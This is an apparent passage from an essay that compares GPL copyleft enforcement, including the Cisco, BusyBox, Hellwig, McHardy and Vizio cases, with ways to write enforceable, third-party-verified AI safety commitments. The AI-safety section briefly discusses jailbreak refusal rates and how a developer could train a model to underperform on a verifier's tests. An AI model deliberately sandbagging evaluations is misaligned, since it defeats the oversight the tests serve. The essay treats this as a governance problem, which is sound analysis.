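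OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as one of the ways the company had tried to set up its structure to produce a good outcome. The promise is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman wrote there that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he did not mention the 2018 sentence. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say what would trigger this or promise to stop competing.

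Safety frameworks are more detailed, and some of their thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one for AI that speeds up AI research. The company will consider it met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause of the acceleration.

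Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose AI normally improves each year as much as it would from a ninefold increase in the computing used for training. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase in computing (9 × 9), because the gains multiply. According to its change log, Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 because readers could have taken the doubling to refer to researchers' productivity. Doubling their productivity does not necessarily double progress.

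The definition is careful, but several of its terms leave room for judgement. An outsider can calculate 81 from nine, but Anthropic estimates both the nine and the share of progress that comes from automation. The phrase "observe or expect" also lets the company act on a forecast. In November 2026 it decided that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Discretion led to an earlier warning in this case, but the same wording would have allowed Anthropic to wait.

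Anthropic also has some discretion over what it does at this threshold. It plans, among other things, to keep logs of all critical AI development activities and to publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. It lists stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit unconditionally to following them on its own.

### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a developer offers to promise in a contract that it "will not deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards." OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

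OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model that the company had placed at its higher "Critical" threshold, based on the model's ability to carry out computer attacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, so even a loosely worded promise can affect what a company does. It then said it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. Someone who disagreed would have found it very hard to prove a breach, because the standard was the company's own judgement.

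The drafter can replace the vague words one at a time. Cyberattacks are a good subject for a testable duty because testers can see whether they succeed. OpenAI's Critical threshold already describes a model that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. To make "dangerous" testable, the drafter can replace "many" with a number and have an outsider choose the systems.

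"Adequate" is harder to define. A contract could require the model to refuse a certain percentage of harmful requests, but it is better to measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, because a high refusal rate could mislead a judge. On OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for an earlier model. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%, though real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the model's refusals.

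"Deploy" also needs a definition. If it only meant release to the public, a developer could use a dangerous model throughout its own business without triggering the duty, much as Bolt can run a modified program privately under the GPL. The rewritten promise might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> (1) To deploy a model is to let anyone outside the team that builds and tests it use it, including other employees. (2) At least 60 days before deploying a new model, the Developer will give the Verifier access to it with its safeguards switched off. (3) The Verifier will choose 20 widely used programs with current security updates and have the model try to break into each without human help, using up to $10,000 of computing per program. If the model breaks into two or more, it is a Covered Model. (4) The Verifier will then ask ten skilled testers to spend 100 hours each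 trying to get a working attack from a Covered Model with its safeguards switched on. (5) The Verifier will report in writing within 45 days of receiving access. The Developer will not deploy a model until the Verifier has reported that it is not a Covered Model, or that all ten testers failed. (6) The Developer will submit each deployed model for a new test every six months. If it does not have a new favourable report 45 days after submitting the model, it will end all access to the model within 72 hours. (7) The Verifier is the first organisation listed in Schedule A that is able to act.

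Suppose the Verifier gets access on 1 March. It reports on 10 April that the model broke into three programs and that one tester obtained a working attack. The developer releases the model on 5 May. It has given enough notice but has broken paragraph 5, and the judge can establish this from the report and the release date. Under the original wording, both sides would have called experts to argue about whether the safeguards were adequate.

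Paragraph 5 also requires the developer to wait for a favourable report, even if the Verifier says nothing. The original promise let the developer go ahead unless someone proved that it should not. The GPL has a similar default, since violating version 2 automatically ends the violator's permission. A slow Verifier could hold up a harmless product, which is one reason Schedule A lists replacement Verifiers.

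A drafter could list existing organisations. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined unpublished evidence for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In November 2026 OpenAI began working with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors with access inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes and conflicts of interest, which a contract would also need.

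The Verifier must also be free to get the best performance out of the model, since a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

The rewritten promise still contains loose terms, such as "widely used" and "skilled", and the Verifier now has most of the discretion the developer used to have. The promise also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could pass every test in it. The drafter would need a separate set of paragraphs for each serious risk.

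### When precise wording goes out of date

Many people at AI companies would object that nobody can write such clauses well enough in advance. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its policy that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its first policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that commitment as a "binary trigger" that the company replaced with more flexible responses. Holden Karnofsky, who supports the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, according to the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

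Tests quickly become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might already have seen some of the answers, so the company built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. A contract that relied on the old test could not have distinguished Astra from a stronger model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the published safety frameworks of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most others do not.

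Precise terms can also make people do worse work to comply. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations at three-month intervals. In 2024 the company admitted that it had completed one set three days late, and said the delay had produced better results. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Because the deadline was exact, the company acknowledged a failure that it could easily have overlooked under a promise to test "regularly". But Anthropic could change the deadline by itself, whereas changing a contract would have required the other party's consent.

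Evasion is perhaps the more serious problem, and TiVo is a good example of it. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on the Verifier's tests, or sell two models that each fall just below the threshold but can carry out an attack together.

One reply is to let an outside body update the tests. The developer would promise to pass whatever test the body currently uses, and the contract would fix only what the test has to measure. Anthropic suggests that standards organisations and auditors might review developers' safety arguments in the short term, though under voluntary arrangements. The contract would have to make each new test binding on the developer. The GPL, by contrast, often leaves the choice of version to the recipient. The Free Software Foundation can publish new versions, and many programs allow use under version 2 "or any later version", so a manufacturer that dislikes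 version 3's installation rule can keep using such a program under version 2.

Few developers would sign if the outside body could raise the requirements without limit, so the contract could require several months' notice of a new test and let an arbitrator reject one that measures something different from the agreed danger. It could also say that, once the body declares a test worn out, every new model counts as a Covered Model until there is a replacement, which would give the developer a strong reason to help produce one.

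The other reply is to combine rules with standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance, like a speed limit, while a standard leaves a judge to apply a general idea afterwards, like a duty to drive carefully. Rules are easier to test but also easier to get round. The GPL uses a rule when it lists what must be handed over, and a standard when it defines source code as the form programmers prefer for making changes.

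The rewritten promise could add that the developer will not design, test or release a model in a way intended to avoid the other paragraphs. Deciding what the developer intended, probably from internal messages, would take a judge longer than comparing two dates. But this would usually be necessary only when a developer had passed the tests in a suspicious way, and the other paragraphs would still settle ordinary cases.

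## Checking whether the duty is being kept

A judge can apply even a clear duty only to facts that someone has discovered and can prove. Evidence is easier to get under copyleft, because anyone who suspects that Bolt's router contains Ana's program can buy one and inspect it.

### How a copyleft violation comes to light

An engineer starts with the firmware, the software built into a device. Manufacturers often publish it for customers to download, and otherwise the engineer can try to copy it from the device. Compiled programs keep recognisable text, such as error messages, which search tools can match against known programs. The engineer then looks for the source code or the written offer to supply it. If Bolt has provided neither, the engineer has found a breach without Bolt's help.

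Bradley Kuhn has enforced the GPL since the late 1990s, first at the Free Software Foundation and later at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free software charity. In *The Anatomy of a Modern GPL Violation* (2009), he wrote that some curious developer eventually buys any mass-market product, examines it and emails him about it. He considered a company's odds of getting away with a violation "incredibly low", though a firm with five customers might manage it. In *GPL Enforcement* (2009), he advised people who find a violation to ask the company politely for the source code and then tell the copyright holder. He advised against public accusations because he believed that public ridicule of Cisco in 2003 had prolonged his negotiations with the company.

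The copyright holder, or a charity acting for it, checks the report and writes to the company. *Some Thoughts on Conservancy's GPL Enforcement* (Kuhn 2012) lists the usual requests, which ask the company to comply with every free software licence that applies to the product, appoint a compliance officer, and pay the cost of bringing the company into compliance. The company then sends source code, and engineers check whether they can build the program from it. Often they can't, so they send back a list of what is missing. The Software Freedom Conservancy calls these rounds of correction the longest and most difficult part of enforcement. Very few disputes reach court. Kuhn wrote that he sued only over egregious violations, after the company had repeatedly ignored attempts to talk.

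The best-known early case concerned the WRT54G, a home router sold by Cisco's subsidiary Linksys. In June 2003 hobbyists discovered that it contained Linux and BusyBox, a compact set of standard utilities for small devices, and that customers had received no source code. Kuhn led a group of copyright holders who obtained nearly all of the code by early 2004. Volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, replacement router software that now runs on products from most major manufacturers.

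### Lawsuits and their settlements

Harald Welte, who wrote part of Linux's firewall code, started gpl-violations.org in January 2004 after finding several companies that were using his work without complying. He won an injunction in a Munich court that year. Other Linux developers transferred rights to him so that he could also pursue products containing none of his own code. According to *About the gpl-violations.org project*, the project had finished 100 cases by June 2006 and succeeded in all of them, in or out of court. In its early court cases it asked only for orders to stop the violation, not for damages, according to its *Legal FAQ*.

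The project depended on a few volunteers. Welte, in a comment on the Linux news site LWN (2012), put the total at more than 200 cases but said the project was then limiting itself to ten at a time because it had few resources. It was later dormant for some years, and in 2015 Welte was planning to resume enforcement.

In September 2007, two BusyBox developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley, sued Monsoon Multimedia in the first American lawsuit to enforce the GPL. Monsoon, which made devices for watching home television remotely, quickly agreed to comply, but the developers wanted more. Their lawyer told LinuxDevices that if late compliance were enough, anyone could violate the licence until caught.

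The case settled about six weeks after it began. Software Freedom Law Center's *BusyBox Developers and Monsoon Multimedia Agree to Dismiss GPL Lawsuit* (2007) reports that Monsoon agreed to appoint a compliance officer, publish the source code, make substantial efforts to tell earlier customers about their rights, and pay an undisclosed sum. In return, Monsoon regained permission to distribute BusyBox. A similar settlement with Xterasys, which made networking products, went further by requiring the company to stop distributing BusyBox until the Software Freedom Law Center had confirmed that the published source was complete.

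Several more suits were settled in 2008, including one against Verizon, which had supplied its customers with devices made by Actiontec. In December 2009 Andersen and the Conservancy sued 14 companies at once, including Best Buy, Samsung and JVC. In *The Strategic GPL Enforcement Initiative*, the Conservancy reports that it achieved compliance in all 14 cases. One defendant, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, did not defend itself, so the developers' lawyers had to ask for a default judgment against it.

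The Free Software Foundation's dispute with Cisco shows how long the friendly approach can last. It began in 2003 with the Linksys router, and new violations kept appearing before Cisco had fixed the old ones. *The FSF raises the stakes for Cisco* (Corbet, 2008) describes how Linksys would release a product without source code, negotiate, publish source that was sometimes incomplete, and then do the same with its next product. Corbet thought the cause was probably negligence, since Linksys bought its hardware from Asian suppliers who paid little attention to licences. Brett Smith, the Foundation's compliance engineer, wrote in *More background about the Cisco case* (2008) that customers' requests for source often went unanswered.

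The Foundation sued Cisco in December 2008. According to its press release (2008), it had enforced its licences for fifteen years without going to court. Its complaint listed several things Cisco had refused to do, including informing past customers and giving the Foundation regular compliance reports. Cisco settled five months later. Under the terms in *FSF and Cisco Settle GPL Dispute* (2009), it would appoint a Free Software Director for Linksys, who would report periodically to the Foundation. Cisco also agreed to notify past customers, keep the source code available and make a payment, and the Foundation would continue its own monitoring of Linksys. The GPL had let the Foundation inspect finished products, but the Foundation had to sue to get reports on what Cisco was doing to prevent further violations.

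### How common violations are

In August 2009 Kuhn set out to find one new company violating the GPL every day for a year, and by November he was still on schedule. He estimated that about 98% of the violations he had handled since 1998 were unintentional. Hundreds needed attention at any time, and very few people were working on them. But he saw progress in wireless routers, where years of near-constant enforcement had made violations the exception.

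In a later study, *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2022) collected 34,136 firmware images, mainly to look for security flaws, and identified the third-party software in each. They found 2,478 commercial images from ten vendors that potentially violated the GPL or the Affero GPL. They asked the vendors for some of the source code, leaving out one that was helping with the study, and none replied.

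That count may be too high, because 1,769 of the images came from four vendors that offered source code on their websites, and the study reports only that some of their source was missing. The count also cannot be used to estimate the rate of violation across the industry, since the researchers did not choose a representative sample of images. Still, the vendors' silence is hard to explain if they were ready to honour their written offers.

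People who enforce the licence have become more pessimistic. In his talk *25 Years of Copyleft Enforcement* (2024), Kuhn said that nearly every company shipping Linux-based devices fails to comply willingly. He said that Welte's cases and the BusyBox suits had helped greatly, but that companies began planning to violate the licence in their next products as soon as the cases ended. In about 2020 the Conservancy described companies that stalled in private talks and in effect told it to sue. The software company VMware eventually complied, but by removing Linux from a product that was already near the end of its life.

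Enforcers deal mostly with violators, so they may underestimate how many companies comply quietly. Their record of success also covers only the cases they had time for. Published figures do not show what share of all violations anyone resolves, and a reader in an LWN discussion (2021) suggested that the Conservancy regularly count the incidents it could not pursue for lack of money or staff. The evidence does indicate that companies usually comply when someone pursues them persistently, and that enforcers leave many violations alone.

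### Whether friendly enforcement makes violation cheap

The Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published *The Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement* in 2015. The main goal is compliance, and a lawsuit is a last resort. Enforcers should confirm a violation before accusing anyone, offer to keep talks confidential, and never accept payment to overlook a problem. They should give first-time violators of version 2 a chance to regain their permission, as version 3 does automatically. They may ask for the cost of their time, but they should not put financial gain first and usually need not pursue all the damages copyright law allows.

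The obvious criticism is that a company loses little by waiting to be caught, and the principles acknowledge this. They state that enforcement without a financial penalty favours bad actors, because only honest companies pay for compliance staff. Kuhn compared such enforcement to stopping speeding drivers and only ever giving them a warning.

Suppose complying with the licence would cost Bolt $100,000, and there is a one in ten chance that anyone would pursue Bolt for ignoring it. If the only consequence is having to comply later, ignoring the licence costs Bolt $10,000 on average. If Bolt must also pay $50,000 for the enforcer's time, the average rises to $15,000. Being caught would have to cost Bolt $1 million in total before ignoring the licence cost as much, on average, as complying.

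Competition makes this worse. *The economic incentive to violate the GPL* (Matthew Garrett, blogging as mjg59, 2012) describes a hypothetical case in which two companies fix different bugs in the same software. Company A publishes its fixes and company B does not, so B can sell a product with both sets. A still gains from other companies' fixes if most of them follow the licence, but if most do not, A helps its rivals and gets little or nothing back. An AI developer that alone delays its releases for testing is in a similar position.

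Defenders of the principles have practical reasons for restraint. Somebody who made a mistake may become a contributor if the first contact is friendly. Large payments could also attract people who enforce for profit, and Welte himself has called collecting huge contractual penalties questionable. Red Hat's *Collaboration in open source license enforcement* (2018) argues that version 2's automatic termination seemed reasonable while one charity held most of the copyrights, but became open to abuse as the number of owners grew. Landley, who had ties to Cisco, disagreed with the Foundation's suit and maintained on LWN that the quieter approach had been working at the company.

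The Conservancy nevertheless concluded in about 2020 that education and goodwill no longer worked, and that the industry had taken advantage of them. Its experience suggests that the effect of a single penalty does not last either if companies can resume their old habits once a case closes. The Cisco settlement dealt with this more directly by continuing the checks afterwards.

### Scoring AI developers on what they publish

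Most AI safety commitments are harder to check than GPL compliance because they concern what happens inside the company. Someone who buys access to a model can see how it answers questions, but not who can copy the weights, whether the developer finished its tests before release, or what its employees are doing with an unreleased model.

Outsiders have therefore mostly compared companies' promises with their public statements. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments, using only the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%).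 The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies averaged only 17% on the promise to protect model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

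Every company had reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse.

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. A company might guard its model weights well but keep the details secret, partly because publishing those details could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own. Scores can also be too high, because a company can earn a point by describing a policy that its staff ignore. The researchers gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

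The 92% average for marking AI-generated images and sound is also misleading. Half the companies made no models that produce images or sound, so many met the indicators because they had nothing to mark. The average was 84% among the eight companies that made such models.

This method is like judging Bolt's compliance from its website without opening a router. It is useful for showing that a company has said nothing, but not for showing that it has kept its word. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would demonstrate completion, and that companies report on each one, for instance six months after making it. A developer that had agreed to this would at least be in breach if it failed to report.

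### Ways of seeing inside a developer

A developer's published risk report describes the dangers of its models and its safeguards, but beyond what the law requires, the developer chooses what to disclose. The report can still include facts that outsiders could not discover. For example, nobody could have learned from using Anthropic's released models that the company had finished some of its evaluations late. A report also records the company's account at a certain date, so an employee or a court can later compare it with internal records. But a developer that has broken a promise on purpose is unlikely to say so in its report.

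Outside auditors who work inside the company, as METR and others have begun to do at OpenAI, can see more. Depending on their access, they may test a model without its safeguards, read records and interview staff. They may still miss a project that nobody mentions to them. The developer usually decides whether to invite them back and what they may publish, whereas Kuhn never needed a manufacturer's permission to examine its products.

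Employees can know about things that never reach an auditor, such as an instruction to skip a test. But one employee may see only a small part of the company, and confidentiality agreements can discourage people from speaking. An AI researcher who reports her employer may also lose her job, a risk that the developer who opened a router and emailed Kuhn did not face. Employees are more likely to come forward if they are protected against retaliation and have a named person to report to, but these measures help little if employees don't know what the company promised.

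An information right in a contract lets the other party demand particular documents or answers. An investor could ask for test results, and a business customer could ask for incident reports. Anthropic's trust also has information rights. The value of these rights depends on whether the holder uses them, and the stockholders who sued MPower's directors had not used theirs. A cloud supplier is unusually well placed to check on a developer because its own records show how much computing the developer uses, but it usually cannot tell from the quantity alone what the computing is for.

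A contract can combine these methods so that each covers some of what another misses. The rewritten promise not to deploy an untested model has a gap of this kind. The Verifier tests the models that it receives, but it might never learn about a model that the developer uses internally and does not submit. The drafter could add:

> (8) Each month the Developer will send the Verifier a list of every model it is training or using, and how much computing each has used. (9) The Developer will instruct its cloud suppliers to tell the Verifier how much computing it has bought. (10) Anyone working for the Developer may report a suspected breach to the Verifier. No confidentiality agreement applies to the report, and the Developer will not penalise anyone for making it. (11) If the Developer does not answer a written question from the Verifier within ten days, it will not deploy another model until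 it has answered.

Suppose the suppliers report 10 million hours of chip use in March and the developer's list accounts for 7 million. The other 3 million might have gone to small experiments or to a model that is not on the list. The Verifier can ask which, and paragraph 11 discourages the developer from stalling the way the Conservancy's opponents did. Xterasys had a similar reason not to stall, because it could not resume distribution until its source code had passed a check.

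The suppliers' figures would reveal much less about a developer that owned its data centres. In that case the Verifier would rely more on employees, and the promise in paragraph 10 would matter more. But employees would not have signed the contract, so one who lost her job after making a report might not be able to enforce that promise herself.

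## Deciding who can sue under a licence or a contract

Like Chen, who wants the source code for the program in his router, an employee who loses her job after writing to the Verifier stands to benefit from a promise that a company made to somebody else. Whether they can sue depends on the kind of claim, because copyright and contract have different rules about who may do so.

### When thousands of people own the code

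American copyright law lets only the owner of a right in a work sue for infringement. Chen owns a router but no share of the copyright, so he cannot sue Bolt for infringement, however obvious the breach. He can only tell Ana, who may or may not act.

Ana wrote her program alone, but thousands of people have written parts of Linux, and they or their employers generally keep the copyright in those parts. The Free Software Foundation avoided this for many of its own programs by asking contributors to transfer their rights to it, so that it could sue over a whole program. Linux has no single owner, so each contributor can in principle sue over his own part without consulting the others, and a company that settles with one can still be sued by the rest. In Germany this has caused two opposite problems.

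Christoph Hellwig, a long-standing Linux developer, sued VMware in Hamburg in 2015 with funding from the Software Freedom Conservancy. VMware's server product, ESXi, combined the company's own closed kernel with driver code from Linux. Hellwig argued that the combination was one derived work, so VMware had to release the source code for all of it under the GPL.

The regional court dismissed the case in July 2016 without deciding that question. The judges treated Hellwig as someone who had modified an existing program, which under German law gave him rights only in modifications creative enough to be protected. He had referred them to the Linux project's public version history, which records who changed which lines, but they wanted him to identify his own contributions, explain why copyright protected them, and show where they appeared in ESXi. The appeal court agreed in February 2019, and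 Hellwig took the case no further.

The judges' demand had some justification, since a defendant needs to know what it is accused of copying. But Linux developers constantly rewrite one another's work, so the share of the code each can claim tends to shrink over time. As a result, a company can break the licence without any individual author being able to easily prove a right to sue.

Patrick McHardy had less trouble. He had been a leading developer of netfilter, the firewall code in Linux that Welte also worked on, and from about 2014 he pursued dozens of companies in Germany over GPL violations. He asked each company to sign an undertaking to comply, with a penalty for each later breach, then looked for another violation, perhaps in a different product, and claimed the penalty. Because the undertaking was a contract with him personally, he no longer had to prove which lines of Linux he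 had written.

Some of these companies had broken the licence, but McHardy earned more if they broke it again, so he had little reason to help them comply. The other netfilter developers suspended him from the project's core team in 2016. In October 2017 a large group of Linux developers promised violators the grace period in version 3, but that promise bound only its signatories. In March 2018 McHardy withdrew a case against the manufacturer Geniatech after appeal judges in Cologne expressed doubts about it. Members of the netfilter team later sued him, and under a settlement announced in January 2022, any enforcement over netfilter code needs a majority vote of the team's active members.

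### A television buyer's claim

In 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio, a television maker that Walmart has since bought, as a customer, which did not depend on owning any of the code. The Conservancy had received its first report about Vizio in 2012, according to *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a talk Gingrich gave as its director of compliance. It bought a Vizio television in 2018 and had bought seven by 2021, according to *Yearslong fight over users' right to tweak smart TV software*. The sets run on Linux and contain more than a dozen programs under copyleft licences, according to Kuhn's *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (2026). PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* counts six failed attempts to supply the source code.

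The Conservancy filed its claim in a California state court in October 2021. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* explains that it asked only for an order that Vizio produce the complete source code, not for money. Before then, only copyright holders had sued over the GPL in the United States.

A contract normally gives rights only to the people who made it. The doctrine of third-party beneficiaries is an exception, which Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Updated Motion for Summary Adjudication in Historic Vizio Case* (2025) illustrates with an example. Alice, a carpenter, agrees to repair Bob's stairs if he pays her fee to her niece Charlotte. If Bob doesn't pay, Charlotte can sue him, although she had no agreement with him. A neighbour who would have enjoyed visiting Bob on safer stairs can't sue, because Alice and Bob didn't make the contract for the neighbour's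 benefit. On the Conservancy's theory, Linux's developers are in Alice's position, Vizio is in Bob's, and the people who buy its televisions are in Charlotte's.

This argument works only if the GPL is a contract. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021), a blog commentary, notes that the Conservancy presented the GPL as an ordinary exchange, in which Vizio received permission to use the software and accepted duties in return. If Moglen was right that the GPL is only a licence, a buyer has no contract to enforce.

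Vizio first tried to end the case by moving it to federal court and arguing that copyright law displaced the contract claim. The Conservancy was not suing as a copyright owner, so it would have lost if that argument had succeeded. In May 2022 the federal judge sent the case back to state court. Copyright lets an owner stop others from copying but gives nobody a right to receive source code, so the promise to supply it was an extra element that contract law could govern.

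Vizio then asked the state court for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Judge Sandy Leal refused in December 2023. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) sets out the test from a 2019 decision, *Goodewardene v. ADP*. An outsider must show that the contract would in fact benefit them, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only whether letting buyers sue fitted the GPL.

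The judge relied on the text of version 2 of the GPL. Under its preamble, distributors must make sure that recipients can get the source code, and section 3 allows a written offer to supply it to "any third party". She concluded that letting recipients enforce this right was "both essential and necessary" to the GPL's objectives. She rejected Vizio's argument that copyright holders could enforce it instead, reasoning that they would pay all the costs of a lawsuit and get no real benefit.

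McHardy did benefit, but by collecting penalties. The judge's point applies even more strongly to AI safety, because a business customer that enforced a developer's promise to test its models would be paying lawyers to delay a product it wanted to buy.

### What the Free Software Foundation had said

Vizio's best evidence came from the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL. For years, the Foundation said in its GPL FAQ that the copyright holders had the power to enforce the licence. In March 2024, Judge Leal partly denied the Conservancy's request to rule before trial that buyers were third-party beneficiaries. She found that Vizio had presented evidence that the Foundation did not intend third parties to enforce the licence, which left a factual dispute about intent.

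Vizio then subpoenaed the Foundation to testify. The Foundation called Vizio's use of the answer "both malicious and ironic" in *FSF to be deposed in SFC v Vizio, updates relevant FAQ entry* (2024). It reworded the answer to state that copyright holders can enforce the GPL and to encourage users to get source code through any legal mechanism available to them. Its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, gave evidence in support of the Conservancy.

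In a tentative ruling in December 2025, the judge wrote that the new evidence did not resolve the dispute created by the Foundation's "conflicting prior statements".

Defenders of the buyers' claim can reasonably reply that the contract, if there is one, is between Vizio and the people who wrote the software. *Is the contract restricted to the buyers* (pizza, 2026), a reader's comment on LWN, points out that the Foundation is not a party to it. Another reader, SLi, answered that the Foundation had strongly influenced how everyone understood the licence. If the Foundation, the most committed advocate of free software, said that only copyright owners could sue, it is harder to believe that Linux's developers and Vizio understood the GPL to give buyers that right.

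Neither version of the Foundation's answer is strong evidence. The Foundation changed the wording two and a half years after the lawsuit began, when it openly supported one side. The earlier version treated the GPL as a copyright licence and was mainly advice for people who wanted to report a violation. It did not address whether a buyer might also have a claim in contract.

### A trial that keeps moving

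The Conservancy's second argument does not require buyers to be third-party beneficiaries. Vizio's televisions have a menu that offers the source code on request, and the Conservancy says that one of its employees accepted the offer through Vizio's customer support. If so, Vizio made a contract directly with the Conservancy. In December 2025 the judge was leaning towards agreeing that such a request creates a contract, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Q&A with SFC staff tomorrow* (2025).

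Later that month she ruled for Vizio on a different point, holding that version 2 does not require a manufacturer to let users reinstall software on its televisions in a way that keeps all the original features or keeps the sets working properly. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026) reports that Vizio had to supply source code that people could revise and use "in other applications".

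The Conservancy replied that it had never asked for this. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), it wants the installation scripts so that owners can put their own software on the sets, and it accepts that Vizio's television app might then stop working. Lawyers for manufacturers read the ruling more broadly, as permission to lock devices. On their reading, a buyer who wins the right to sue may receive code that they cannot run on their television.

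On 17 February 2026 Judge Leal sent the main dispute to trial. She found the beneficiary question unsettled, partly because the evidence about the licence's intent and scope conflicted, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. She also found that the parties disagreed about who had asked Vizio's customer support for the code, and when. The Conservancy will have to prove that a contract existed, that Vizio broke it, and that the breach caused harm. Baker Botts expects harm to be difficult to prove for a charity that wants to promote a principle.

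The court had already postponed the trial several times. It dropped a January 2026 date because an older case needed the time, then scheduled a jury trial for 10 August, but that date passed too. In September the Software Freedom Conservancy described the case as ongoing and gave the trial date as "late 2026". It still did so on 4 December and had announced no verdict. More than five years after the Conservancy sued, and after failed mediation and a ten-hour deposition, it is still unclear whether a person who buys a device can enforce the GPL.

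A win would not bind other courts, because California's trial courts do not set precedents, but it could encourage similar claims. *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026) suggests that carmakers could face them next, since modern dashboards also run on open-source software.

### Writing the right to sue into a safety contract

Clearer drafting could have avoided much of this argument. Version 2 of the GPL promises source code to third parties but doesn't state whether they can sue for it. A reader commenting on LWN thought that judges in most American states would read that silence to mean they can't, and that California is unusual in letting a claimant argue that the parties intended otherwise. In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a third party enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. The contract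 has to identify the third party by name, class or description, but the third party need not exist when the parties sign.

The rewritten promise about testing could therefore continue:

> (12) The parties intend paragraphs 2 to 11 to benefit the organisations listed in Schedule B. Each of them may sue the Developer in its own name to make it comply with those paragraphs, without having to show financial loss. (13) Anyone working for the Developer may sue in the same way if the Developer penalises them for a report under paragraph 10. (14) Nobody else outside this agreement may enforce it. (15) A listed organisation will give the Developer ten days' notice before suing, unless the Developer is about to deploy a model. The organisation will not accept money for dropping a claim, apart from its reasonable costs.

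If the developer signed this with a business customer and then released a model on 5 May without a favourable report, the customer might be pleased to have the model and do nothing. An organisation in Schedule B could still go to court with the report and the release date. It would not have to argue about what the parties meant, because paragraph 12 settles that. Unlike Hellwig, it also would not have to prove that it owned anything. Paragraph 15 was included because of McHardy.

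Paragraph 12 is not enough on its own. Federal courts require a claimant to show a concrete injury, and the parties cannot waive this requirement, so the contract should send disputes to a state court or an arbitrator. The developer and its customer should also avoid public explanations that contradict the text. Vizio was still using the Foundation's answer, a short piece of general guidance, in court decades after the licence appeared.

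### Choosing who may sue

The choice of names for Schedule B matters as much as the wording. Users are numerous and some will suffer if a model is unsafe, but most of them want better models soon. The subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 complained that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Users also rarely know what happened before a release. They are better placed to enforce a promise about something they can see, such as a duty to tell customers about a data leak. A developer could put such a promise in its terms of sale, which would make each customer a party to the contract, so they would not need to sue as third-party beneficiaries.

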